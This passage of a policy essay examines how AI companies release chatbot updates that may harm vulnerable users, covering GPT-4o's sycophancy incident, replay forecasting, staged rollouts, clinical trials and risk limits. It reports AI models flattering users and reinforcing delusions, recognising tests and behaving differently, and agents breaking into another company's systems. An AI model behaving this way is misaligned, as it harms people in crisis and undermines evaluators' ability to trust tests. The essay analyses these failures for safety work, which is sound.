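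The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is similarly cautious about training models not to manipulate people. Most methods have had mixed success or require cumbersome testing, and training a model to be truthful can accidentally reward deception that is harder to detect.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of approval training going wrong in a widely used product. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May 2025, it said it had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal, while also changing how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but the company believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' ratings probably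 made the problem worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. Expert testers mostly commented on tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. Some felt vaguely uneasy, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable A/B test.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

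Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a release, even if A/B tests looked good. It planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and, in some cases, to let volunteers try new models first. It also promised more personalisation, including a choice of personalities. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about personalisation, because a model that knows more about a user may wrongly agree with them more often.

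Defenders of early release can point to how quickly OpenAI found and reversed the fault. The company also learned how many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it said had been less common a year earlier. That would have been difficult to learn from tests alone.

However, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If OpenAI's later estimate of 0.15% also applied in April, about 750,000 of them showed signs of suicidal planning or intent in a typical week. Even a release lasting a few days could have reached many people in danger. *Position* (2026), which argues that companies should train models to serve users' wellbeing, describes sycophancy as a predictable result of rewarding affirmation. OpenAI already knew about the risk and some of its testers had misgivings, so it did not need to release the model to hundreds of millions of users to learn that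 the problem was possible.

The episode supports only part of Williams and colleagues' warning. Approval ratings probably helped make the model more sycophantic, but in its two accounts OpenAI did not report separate results for vulnerable users or suggest that the model singled them out. The flattery was widespread, which helps explain why people noticed it so quickly.

A fault that affected only a small group could have lasted much longer. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, a commentary drawing on press accounts of users whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, concludes that the update made an existing problem much worse. These anecdotes cannot show how common the problem was. But if they are right, restoring the old version fixed the flattery that everyone could see and left some people in crisis with a chatbot that had been reinforcing their delusions before the update.

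## Whether the same lessons could be learned at less risk to vulnerable people

GPT-4o's flattery was so widespread that OpenAI could probably have found it by running a few thousand old conversations through the new model, if someone had thought to check the replies for sycophancy. Companies can look for such faults with simulations or small supervised studies, or they can keep people at risk away from new versions. These methods are all harder to use when a fault affects only a small group.

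### Replaying old conversations

In OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method, an unreleased model writes the next reply in a random sample of recent conversations. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about using a tool or fostering emotional dependence. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often the model will behave badly after release, and can then check the forecast by grading real replies the same way.

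Replayed conversations are more realistic than most tests. Models often recognise an artificial test and may behave differently because of it. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use, the model labelled about 99% or more of the conversations from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of both replayed and real conversations.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI compared the forecasts with what happened. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of one kind of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult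 prompts.

For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as with GPT-5.2. That assumption would also have been more accurate in all three mental health categories.

| Prohibited replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
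| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The rate for emotional reliance rose to two and a half times its previous level, although the forecast was slightly below the old rate. These rates are low, and many prohibited replies do no damage, but a company relying on this forecast would have had no warning of the increase.

The team traces its largest errors mainly to differences between the replay system and the real product, which engineers can reduce. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.2 when the company replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with the same model. This shows that the replay has become more faithful, but forecasts for a new model may be less accurate. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it forecast that prohibited replies about mental health would fall from about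 0.03% to 0.02% of all replies.

### What a replay leaves out

A random sample of conversations contains few people in crisis. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% possible signs of psychosis or mania. A million randomly chosen messages would therefore include about 500 with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, but only about 100 with possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a new model answered 1% of messages of the second kind dangerously, there would be only a 63% chance that those 100 included even one dangerous answer.

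The company could instead search its records for such conversations and replay tens of thousands of them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues suggest a similar approach for rare failures: sampling more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. Publishing results for people in crisis separately would also help, since a rate per 100,000 replies, like an average risk, can hide a small group.

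The replay also stops after one reply. In the team's preliminary experiments, longer simulations did not noticeably improve its forecasts, but those forecasts covered all kinds of misbehaviour together. Delusions can build up over weeks, and tests with simulated patients suggest that a chatbot's own earlier replies help push a conversation in a dangerous direction. A replayed conversation contains the old model's earlier replies, so it can't show where the new model would have led the user by that point in the conversation. It also can't show whether anyone got hurt.

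OpenAI's sample excludes ChatGPT's Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and users who have not let the company use their data to improve its models. People may choose Temporary Chat or decline to share their data because they are discussing something painful. If so, the sample would miss some of the users who are most important to include.

Deployment Simulation therefore depends on earlier users, including some who were in crisis when they talked to an older and perhaps more dangerous model. Replaying their conversations puts them in no further danger, however many new models OpenAI tests, but they do give up some privacy. OpenAI automatically removes identifying details and reports only totals. Even so, people who left a default setting on may not realise that a company might reuse a conversation they had in crisis as a test.

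Using conversations from people who explicitly agreed to share them would avoid much of this problem. The public dataset WildChat contains chats from 2023 and 2024 by users who received free access to ChatGPT and consented to the release of anonymised transcripts. Forecasts based on these older chats were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private data. They still correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside researchers can also use WildChat, so they do not have to rely on a company's own forecasts.

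Simulation can also protect bystanders from AI agents that act on other people's computers. Testing an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore replayed about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions and had another model imitate the files, websites and other tools. When the imitating model had enough information about the original session, a model asked to pick out the real session did little better than chance. Tests need careful isolation because they can be dangerous themselves. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI tightened its controls on training and evaluation, according to *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

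### What a random rollout hides

A staged rollout measures the effect on real people while limiting how many of them a fault can reach. Suppose that an update seriously harms 1 in 1,000 members of a vulnerable group, G, that makes up 0.15% of users, and harms nobody else. The chance that a trial with *n* members of G includes at least one case is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which reaches 95% at about 3,000 members. If the company picks users at random, it needs 2 million of them to include that many.

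| Users chosen at random | Members of G among them | Expected cases of serious harm | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 | 0.15 | 14% |
| 500,000 | 750 | 0.75 | 53% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,500 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 2,000,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 100,000,000 (everyone) | 150,000 | 150 | almost 100% |

Stopping at 2 million users is far better than launching to everyone, since it exposes 3,000 members of G instead of 150,000. But the company would learn just as much about G by recruiting 3,000 consenting members. In both cases, 3,000 vulnerable people try the update, and about three of them are seriously harmed if nobody intervenes. In the random rollout, the members of G are scattered among 2 million accounts, they don't know they are in a test, and nobody is monitoring them specifically. The rollout looks safer because three cases among 2 million people is a tiny rate, but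 each member of G faces the same risk as in the smaller study.

The table also assumes that the company notices every case. If it notices only half, it needs 4 million users for the same chance of noticing one, and about six people will have come to harm. Noticing a case doesn't establish that the update caused it, because some members of G may come to harm without the update.

A trial that finds no harm is only partly reassuring. If none of the 3,000 members is harmed, the company can be reasonably confident that the risk is below about 1 in 1,000, but a risk just below that would still mean almost 150 cases after a full launch.

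Supervision can reduce the harm as well as reveal it. Staff who read the conversations can step in when someone starts to deteriorate, and they can count warning signs without waiting for injuries. Suppose 20 people show a clear warning sign for each one who comes to serious harm. Then 1 in 50 members of G show a warning sign, and a study of about 150 people has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, so the company may never need to expose all 3,000.

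Finding volunteers is harder than choosing accounts at random. If one member of G in ten agreed to take part, the company would have to approach 30,000 members and would need a pool of 20 million users to find them. People who volunteer for a study may also be more stable or better supported than those who don't. A random rollout is still useful after the supervised study, as a check on people the study failed to recruit.

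OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) acknowledges that bad replies in sensitive situations are so rare, and A/B tests so small, that the resulting measurements have "wide error bars". Before the launch, GPT-5.1 Instant failed about 12% of the company's difficult mental health tests, compared with 6% for the October version of GPT-5. On emotional reliance, its failure rate was 5.5%, up from 1.4%. The A/B test suggested that the new model did slightly better on mental health and slightly worse on emotional reliance, but OpenAI had little statistical confidence in either result.

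Tests that exposed no users to the model had given OpenAI a warning, though the model still did better on them than the August version of GPT-5. The A/B test was too small to confirm or dismiss the warning. The company could have run a supervised study of the kind of user the warning concerned. Instead, it released the model and got a more precise answer by continuing to measure its use by the public.

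### The order of a drug trial

Drug developers usually widen exposure to a new drug in four phases, which Chien and colleagues summarise. Phase I tests safety and finds a suitable dose in a few people. Phase II examines whether it works, and phase III tests it more thoroughly in a larger confirmatory trial. Regulators typically approve a drug after a successful phase III, and phase IV looks for long-term effects once patients are using it.

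A chatbot update often goes from in-house tests to an A/B test on random users and then to everyone. The A/B test resembles a phase III drug trial because it randomly assigns users to one of two versions, and what the company learns after the launch resembles phase IV. The earlier stages, in which a small number of people try the product under close observation, are often missing. Vulnerable people then enter the A/B test alongside everyone else, before anyone has watched how a few people like them respond.

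Copying the drug trial phases exactly would not help much, because Phase I often uses healthy volunteers, who can reveal little about how a chatbot affects someone with delusions. A more useful order would begin with replayed conversations and simulated patients, then move to staff and paid adult volunteers. A small clinical study could come next, starting with people whose condition is mild or stable and adding people at higher risk only if the early results are good. During this sequence, the company could release the new version to the general public while keeping people who seem to be at risk on the older one.

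That would take longer than a two-week A/B test. The delay would be hard to justify for a change to how a chatbot formats tables, but easier to justify for a change to its personality, memory or replies to people in distress.

### The Therabot trial

Researchers at Dartmouth College have shown that people with a mental illness can test a chatbot under supervision. They began developing Therabot, a generative AI chatbot trained for psychotherapy, in 2019. They waited to begin a clinical trial until more than 90% of its replies were consistent with good therapeutic practice, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

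The trial included 210 American adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly gave 106 of them access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. For four weeks the app prompted people to talk, and for another four weeks they could start conversations themselves. They used it for about six hours on average.

Depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression, and anxiety symptoms by 31% among those with anxiety. In the eating disorder group, concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%. These percentages compare users with themselves before the trial, and some would have improved anyway. The control group helps account for that, but its members were on a waiting list and knew they were not getting treatment, so part of the difference between the groups may reflect the users' hopes or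 the attention they received.

Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* that staff checked the conversations and intervened 15 times because of safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. That is 28 interventions among 106 users, even though specialists had spent years preparing the chatbot. A company running an ordinary product would not have noticed most of these incidents.

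This kind of care is hard to provide at scale, since a million similar users would need about 264,000 interventions over the same period. Supervised studies are therefore a sensible way to learn about a version before its release, but they can't replace safeguards that work without staff. Michael Heinz, who led the trial, concluded that no generative AI was ready to work "fully autonomously" in mental health. *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), an update from the university, repeats the warning that such systems can become dangerous to people in crisis if no clinician oversees them.

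The trial was also too small to rule out rare harm. If Therabot seriously harmed 1 user in 1,000, a group of 106 would have about a 10% chance of including even one case. The researchers also excluded anyone in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis, according to the trial registration, which Veeva reproduces in *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*. This was a reasonable precaution for a first trial, but it means the results don't cover the people critics of early release worry about most.

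*A conversational agent as a virtual therapist for patients diagnosed with schizophrenia* describes a study at a psychiatric institute in Warsaw, where patients on a relapse prevention ward had sessions with a different chatbot with a similar name, Terabot. An ethics committee approved the study, and the patients were fully informed about it. All of them were stable and in at least partial remission, with staff close by. Studies like this could include people at high risk, but they would still miss anyone who has not yet been diagnosed, such as a young adult in a first psychotic episode.

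A trial of Woebot, another mental health chatbot, is a better model for testing an update. It randomly assigned 160 adults to a version with generative AI or an older version that followed fixed rules, and neither the participants nor the researchers knew who had which version. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* explains that this design isolates the effect of adding generative AI. An AI company deciding whether to replace one version with another needs the same comparison, but with people at higher risk and for longer than this trial's two weeks.

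### The false-alarm problem

A company that wants to leave vulnerable people on an older version, or invite them into a study, first has to find them. This is difficult even with very accurate software, because such people are rare.

Suppose that 0.07% of 800 million weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimated in 2025. Suppose also that a detector flags 90% of these users (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

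| | Show signs | Do not show signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 504,000 | 7,994,400 | 8,498,400 |
| Not flagged | 56,000 | 791,445,600 | 791,501,600 |
| Total | 560,000 | 799,440,000 | 800,000,000 |

Only 504,000 of about 8.5 million flags, or 6%, are correct. The software wrongly flags some 8 million people and misses 56,000 who are in danger. For half of the flags to be correct, it would have to clear about 99.94% of people without symptoms. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

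Whether a 6% success rate is acceptable depends on what the company does when it flags someone. There are about 16 false alarms for every correct flag, so acting on flags does more good than harm only if it helps a person in danger more than about 16 times as much as it burdens someone who is well. A more careful reply or a crisis line number could easily meet that standard, but closing the account or calling the police probably would not. OpenAI passes some sensitive conversations to safer models, one of the milder options, which a wrongly flagged user may barely notice.

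A second check can reduce false alarms. If the company ran another equally accurate detector on the 8.5 million flagged users, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, 85% of the remaining flags would be correct. The two detectors together would miss about 106,000 people in danger. In practice their mistakes would overlap, because both would be reading the same messages. For example, both might flag a novelist who is writing a paranoid character.

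A detector that is too crude to use for restricting people can still help compare two versions of a product. Suppose an update doubles the yearly risk for correctly flagged people from 100 to 200 per 100,000, while the risk for wrongly flagged people falls from 1 to 0.8. The average risk among flagged users then rises from about 7 to about 13 per 100,000. Because the false alarms dilute the effect, the company would need about 460,000 flagged users on each version for a year to detect the increase, instead of 23,500 people it knew to be vulnerable. A large company has enough users for that, and it could notice that the update was dangerous without learning which individuals were ill.

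Detection always reduces privacy, because software has to examine everyone's conversations to find the few that matter. Looking at single messages is less intrusive but less effective. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with a safeguard that combines warning signs from different conversations. Such a system has to store information about a person's worst moments, and Character.AI's bankruptcy showed that such records can be included in a sale.

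### Predicting who is under 18

Age is easier to predict than a crisis, partly because teenagers are more common than users in crisis. If 10% of users were under 18, about 91% of the people flagged by a detector with the same 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be under 18. Among 800 million users, it would still misclassify about 7 million adults as under 18 and miss 8 million teenagers.

ChatGPT estimates age from signals such as how long an account has existed, when and how its owner uses it, and what age they have given. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* adds that using the system helps the company learn which signals make it more accurate. So even this protection depends on iterative deployment. Teenagers whom early versions miss go without the extra safeguards, and adults whom the system mistakes for minors have to prove their age.

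OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that a changed prediction may move an adult's account into the teenage version, ChatGPT for Teens, where it stays until the owner verifies their age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that this has happened to adults who consider the verification process an invasion of privacy. Their complaint is reasonable, but they can at least correct the mistake. Nobody can upload a document to prove that they are not becoming delusional, so a company that restricts people for their apparent state of mind needs to offer a different kind of appeal.

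Once ChatGPT identifies a teenager, it can offer them a safer service instead of blocking them. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra not to engage in romantic role-play with users it knows or believes to be under 18, or to present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships. In the company's tests, Astra followed its rules for teenagers better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six areas, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. These tests don't show whether teenagers are better off. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, support a separate version for minors but ask for evidence that its safeguards work.

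### What exclusion costs

In 2025, Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Such a ban may well be the best choice for a companion app that responds badly to people in crisis. It protects children without waiting for years of research, and the company no longer has to experiment on them to find out what is safe.

A ban on teenage users works only on those whom the company can identify and who then stay away. A teenager who gives a false age gets the adult version, without the protections designed for minors. Others may move to a service with weaker safeguards. A ban also ends the company's research on how to serve teenagers safely, even though some of them keep using its product unnoticed.

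Medicine has had the same problem. Chien and colleagues write that researchers have historically kept pregnant women out of vaccine trials because of possible harm to the fetus, the complexity of pregnancy, and legal obstacles. As a result, these women and their babies have often gone without protection against dangerous infections such as Zika, which usually causes no symptoms in adults but can cause severe birth defects. Each exclusion may have looked cautious to the researchers who made it, but pregnant women still fell ill, and together the exclusions left doctors without the evidence they needed to treat them.

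People in a mental health crisis are in a similar position, except that they can use a chatbot without a prescription. Someone the Therabot researchers turned away for active psychosis could have opened ChatGPT the same evening. Excluding such people from research while they remain free to use the product protects the researchers more than the people excluded. The case for excluding them is much stronger if the company also keeps them on a version whose effects it already understands.

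Shutting vulnerable people out of the product could also do harm. Almost three-quarters of the Therabot group were receiving no other treatment, and the trial's senior author, Nicholas Jacobson, said there are about 1,600 Americans with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Suppose a company banned all 8.5 million users flagged by the detector for psychosis and mania, and this spared each person who was really at risk a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of serious harm. The ban would prevent about 504 cases a year, and about 17,000 people would lose access for each case prevented. If losing the chatbot seriously harmed more than 1 in 17,000 of the banned users, the ban would do more harm than good.

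Nobody knows whether the true figure is higher or lower. Most of the people wrongly flagged would probably lose only a convenience, but some might lose the one place where they talked about their problems. Moving flagged users to a safer model, or leaving them on the previous version, avoids most of this loss and is easy to reverse when the detector is wrong. Neither would help the 56,000 people the detector missed, so the version everyone else receives also has to be reasonably safe for someone in a crisis.

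## What limits on each group's risk would require in practice

A company that can sometimes keep vulnerable people on an older version of its AI system still has to decide when to do so, and how much extra risk they may bear when it can't. A distributional constraint limits how much risk any one group may bear, whatever the total. Regulators of radiation and dangerous workplaces have used such limits for decades, but lawmakers have barely begun to apply them to AI.

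### Five rules and one update

Let nᵢ be the number of people in group i, rᵢ their yearly risk of serious harm under a proposed version, and bᵢ their risk under the current one. Σ means the sum over all groups. The hypothetical update raises the risk for the vulnerable group, G, from 100 to 200 per 100,000 and lowers everyone else's from 1 to 0.8. The rule determines whether the company may launch it to everyone.

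| Rule | In symbols | Launch to everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise total harm | Smallest Σ nᵢrᵢ | Yes, because cases fall from about 1,149 to 1,099 |
| Minimise total harm under a ceiling, c | Smallest Σ nᵢrᵢ with rᵢ ≤ c for every group | Only if c is at least 200 per 100,000 |
| Let no group become worse off | Smallest Σ nᵢrᵢ with rᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every group | No, because G's risk rises |
| Protect the group at greatest risk | Smallest value of the largest rᵢ | No, because the largest risk rises from 100 to 200 |
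| Weight some groups' harms more heavily | Smallest Σ wᵢnᵢrᵢ | No, if a case in G counts more than about 1.33 times as much as any other |

The rule that no group may become worse off favours whichever version came first. It would stop the company from introducing the update, because that would double G's risk. But if the company had started with the update, the rule would also stop it from switching to the other version, because everyone else's risk would rise by 0.2 per 100,000, even though G's would halve.

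Protecting the group at greatest risk can demand too much of everyone else. An update that raised G's risk from 100 to 101 per 100,000 would add one or two cases a year. Even if it also prevented all 999 cases among other users, the company would have to reject it.

A ceiling avoids both problems, but it lets G's risk rise to the limit. A ceiling below 100 would rule out even the old version, so the company would have to improve the product or withdraw it from G. Weights discourage every increase in G's risk but set no maximum, so G could face almost any level of risk if enough other people gained.

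### Giving different groups different versions

These verdicts assume that everyone must get the same version. If the company can leave G on the old one, it has better choices. The last row of this table uses a detector that finds 90% of G and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| Option | G's yearly risk per 100,000 | Everyone else's | Total cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version for everyone | 100 | 1.0 | about 1,149 |
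| Update for everyone | 200 | 0.8 | about 1,099 |
| Update for everyone outside G | 100 | 0.8 | about 949 |
| Update for everyone the detector does not flag | 110 | about 0.8 | about 966 |

If the company can identify G perfectly, the rules no longer conflict. Leaving G on the old version gives the lowest total, makes nobody worse off, and satisfies any ceiling that the old version satisfies.

With the imperfect detector, 15,000 members of G receive the update by mistake, which adds 15 cases among them. About 198 other people escape serious harm. Both strict rules would forbid this because G's average risk rises slightly, and that is hard to defend to the 198. A ceiling of 120 would allow it, as would any weight below about 13. A ceiling combined with a moderate weight therefore seems more sensible than a ban on any increase, although it doubles the risk for the 15,000 people the detector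 missed.

### Limits on radiation and dangerous work

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice most national radiation rules follow, combines a limit on each person's dose with a duty to reduce total exposure. Under its 2007 recommendations, people may introduce a source of radiation only if they expect it to do more good than harm. They must also keep the number of people exposed, and the size of their doses, as low as they reasonably can given economic and social factors. No member of the public may receive more than 1 millisievert a year, and no worker may receive more than an average of 20 millisieverts a year over five years.

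The ICRP's 1990 recommendations call for restrictions on individual doses as well as reductions in the total, because balancing costs and benefits across a whole population can treat some people unfairly. To check the limit for the public, the ICRP advises regulators to estimate the dose of a "representative person", who stands for the more highly exposed members of the population. A nuclear plant that exposed nearby families to doses above the limit would therefore fail the check even if the average dose across the city were low.

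The limits cover only the radiation that regulated activities add, not natural background radiation, which gives the average person about 2.4 millisieverts a year. A limit on risk from chatbots would need the same exclusion, or it would penalise companies for dangers their users already faced. The radiation limits also exclude patients' medical treatment, because patients receive the benefit themselves. By the same reasoning, a person in crisis who benefits from a chatbot might accept more risk from it than would be acceptable to impose on a bystander.

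*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as generally unacceptable for workers. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for society's benefit. The HSE regards a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, a company must reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The figures are guidelines, and a company that stays below them must still make reasonable improvements.

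The invented update adds a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of serious harm, not necessarily death, for members of G. If one case in ten were fatal, the added yearly risk of death would be 1 in 10,000, which is the HSE's limit for the public. If half were fatal, it would be five times the limit.

British practice also has a precedent for weights. HSE guidance on comparing costs and benefits cites evidence to the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. That evidence suggested that a company should spend up to twice the value of the benefit to reduce a low risk to the public, and up to ten times the value for a high one. A weight of two would be enough to reject the invented update. But these factors compare safety with money, and it is harder to justify counting one person's injury more heavily than another's.

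Unlike radiation regulators, AI companies cannot yet estimate people's risk from a quantity they can measure. A dose of 1 millisievert raises a person's lifetime risk of fatal cancer by roughly 1 in 20,000, which is too little to detect in a town's health records. Regulators therefore limit the dose, which they can measure, and estimate the risk from studies of people who received much higher doses. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent to a dose may be the rate of dangerous replies in a standard set of simulated conversations. A regulator could limit that rate for each kind of vulnerable user, but nobody yet knows how many injuries a given rate would cause.

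### Reporting harm by group

Enforcing any of these limits requires measuring each group's risk separately. Before and after a major update, the company would report how many people were in each group, how many incidents and warning signs it found among them, and how uncertain the figures were. It would also report how many people it had turned away, since excluding vulnerable people makes the remaining users look safer.

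Such reports may require health information, which European data protection law restricts. The European Union eased this problem in July 2026 by adding Article 4a to its AI Act, the main European law on AI. The article lets companies use sensitive data to detect and correct bias that is likely to affect people's health or safety, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. Companies must delete the sensitive data afterwards. It is debatable whether an update that endangers people in a crisis counts as biased. For most systems, the article permits companies to check for bias in this way but does not require them to.

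A company's own data will miss people who stop using the product, and bystanders who never used it. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which people report harm from a particular AI product. An administrator would combine the reports over time and act on certain patterns in them. The administrator could be the company, an organisation that uses the product, or an outside body such as a government agency. Relatives could report too, which matters when the injured person has died or is delusional.

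The main model for this is the US system for reporting suspected reactions to vaccines. Officials compare the number of reports of a condition with the number they would expect anyway, and investigate if there are unusually many. Reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, drew attention to some covid vaccines in this way. Dai and colleagues also imagine an activist group collecting reports from a bank's loan applicants to find out whether an algorithm rejects financially healthy Black applicants more often than others. A chatbot regulator could use the same method to look for groups at higher risk.

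Informal complaints are a poor substitute for measuring harm in each group. Posts on social media helped OpenAI notice the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but people share faults that are funny, shocking or widespread. A fault that harms a few hundred isolated people may never produce a popular post.

Public databases of AI incidents have a similar bias, because they rely largely on news reports. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues collected 9,705 entries from three such databases and classified the responses reported in 6,893 of them. The responses ranged from restrictions and compensation to lawsuits and denial. The entries cannot show whether a company kept its promises or whether its response reduced harm. Popchanovska and colleagues also warn that denial can delay the information that regulators and courts need, which prolongs people's exposure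 to the danger.

News coverage can cause a sudden rise in reports from the public, and a campaign could produce false ones. Public reports are therefore best for deciding what to investigate. Measuring the risk requires a known group of people and a reliable way to learn what happened to them.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

A stopping rule states, before a trial or release begins, what evidence will end it. Without one, people who want to launch can always wait for more data.

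The rule for stopping an update has to allow for repeated checking. Suppose a company compares each week's incidents with the usual number, and stops the update if the difference is large enough to occur by chance only 5% of the time. Over a year, a harmless update would have a 93% chance of setting off at least one false alarm, and a company that learned to ignore these alarms would also ignore a real one.

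In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed tests that avoid this problem. Suppose that 3,000 members of G try the update under supervision, and that 20 people show a clear warning sign for each one who comes to serious harm. At the old version's rate, 60 people would show a sign in a year. If the update doubles the risk, 120 will. After t years, if N people have shown a sign, the evidence for a doubled rate over an unchanged one is

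2ᴺ × e^(−60t)

where e is about 2.718. The company stops when this number reaches 100.

After 11 weeks, for example, the company would stop if 25 people had shown a sign, compared with about 13 expected at the normal rate. If the update were harmless, the chance of ever stopping by mistake would be at most 1%, however often the company checked. If the update doubled the risk, the trial would end after about 11 weeks on average, with one or two cases of serious harm instead of the six expected in a full year. The calculation assumes the company knows the normal rate and that one person's crisis does not make another's more likely.

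A company should require less certainty to stop an update than to continue it, because stopping a safe update by mistake delays a small benefit, while continuing a dangerous one can kill people. Lowering the threshold for stopping from 100 to 20 would let the trial stop sooner, but with up to a 5% chance of stopping a harmless update. A single death that a transcript closely connects to the chatbot may also justify a pause, regardless of the statistical results.

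People whose bonuses depend on the launch should not apply the rule. An independent monitor would need access to results for each group, the power to pause a release, and enough technical knowledge to tell whether the company was measuring the right things. It would also need protection from dismissal after an unwelcome decision.

A trial also needs an end date. Millar and Heppner note that Tesla had labelled most of its automated driving features "beta" ever since introducing them. A company that never ends its test can keep excusing faults as early problems. An independent monitor could require the company to show by a set date that the product is acceptable, or else withdraw it.

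### Paying the injured without a trial

Stopping rules reduce harm, but some people will be injured before a release stops. A compensation fund could pay them without requiring proof that the company was careless.

Since 1988, the United States has run such a fund for people injured by routine vaccines. The money comes from a tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. If an injury appears in an official table and begins within a set time after vaccination, the law presumes the vaccine caused it unless the government shows another cause. The fund pays $250,000 for a death. People must generally apply to the fund before suing the manufacturer.

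A similar fund for chatbots could help people who would lose in court. The update injures 150 members of G, but they cannot prove it because another 150 would have been harmed anyway. Paying all 300 people $500,000 each would cost $150 million a year, or $1.50 per user, and half of the money would go to people the product did not injure. Paying each person half as much would cost $75 million. The company's payments would then equal the harm the update caused, but the people it injured would receive only half of what they lost.

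A fund could also still pay claims after a company went bankrupt if companies had paid into it regularly, and its rules could cover bystanders. Each company's charge should rise with the number and seriousness of claims about its product, as an insurance premium does, although that would give companies a reason to dispute claims.

The hardest part would be writing the table of injuries. Doctors know roughly when a reaction to a vaccine is likely to begin, but nobody has comparable evidence about chatbots and psychosis. An early version might cover only cases where records show that a chatbot encouraged a particular delusion or suicide plan shortly before the injury. Even so, a fund could publish figures on its claims, and regulators would learn more from those than from confidential settlements.

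### What European law requires

The AI Act contains some of what such limits would require, but it sets no numerical limit on any group's risk. Article 5(1)(b) comes closest to protecting a group outright. As amended, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies when a system's purpose or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, so a company can break it without intending to.

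The EU AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerable people could cover a companion app that used a disabled user's loneliness to keep them from seeking help. It is less clear whether the ban covers a model that agrees too readily with everyone, because a court would have to decide whether the model exploits anyone. The ban took effect in February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since that August. In *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the think tank Future of Privacy Forum reported that about a year after the ban took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement.

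Further bans to protect bystanders took effect on 2 December 2026. Companies may not sell a system intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. They also may not sell a system that foreseeably produces such images if it lacks reasonable safeguards. These bans would apply to a tool like the one in Grok that people used to make sexualised images, regardless of how many people use it or how much they like it.

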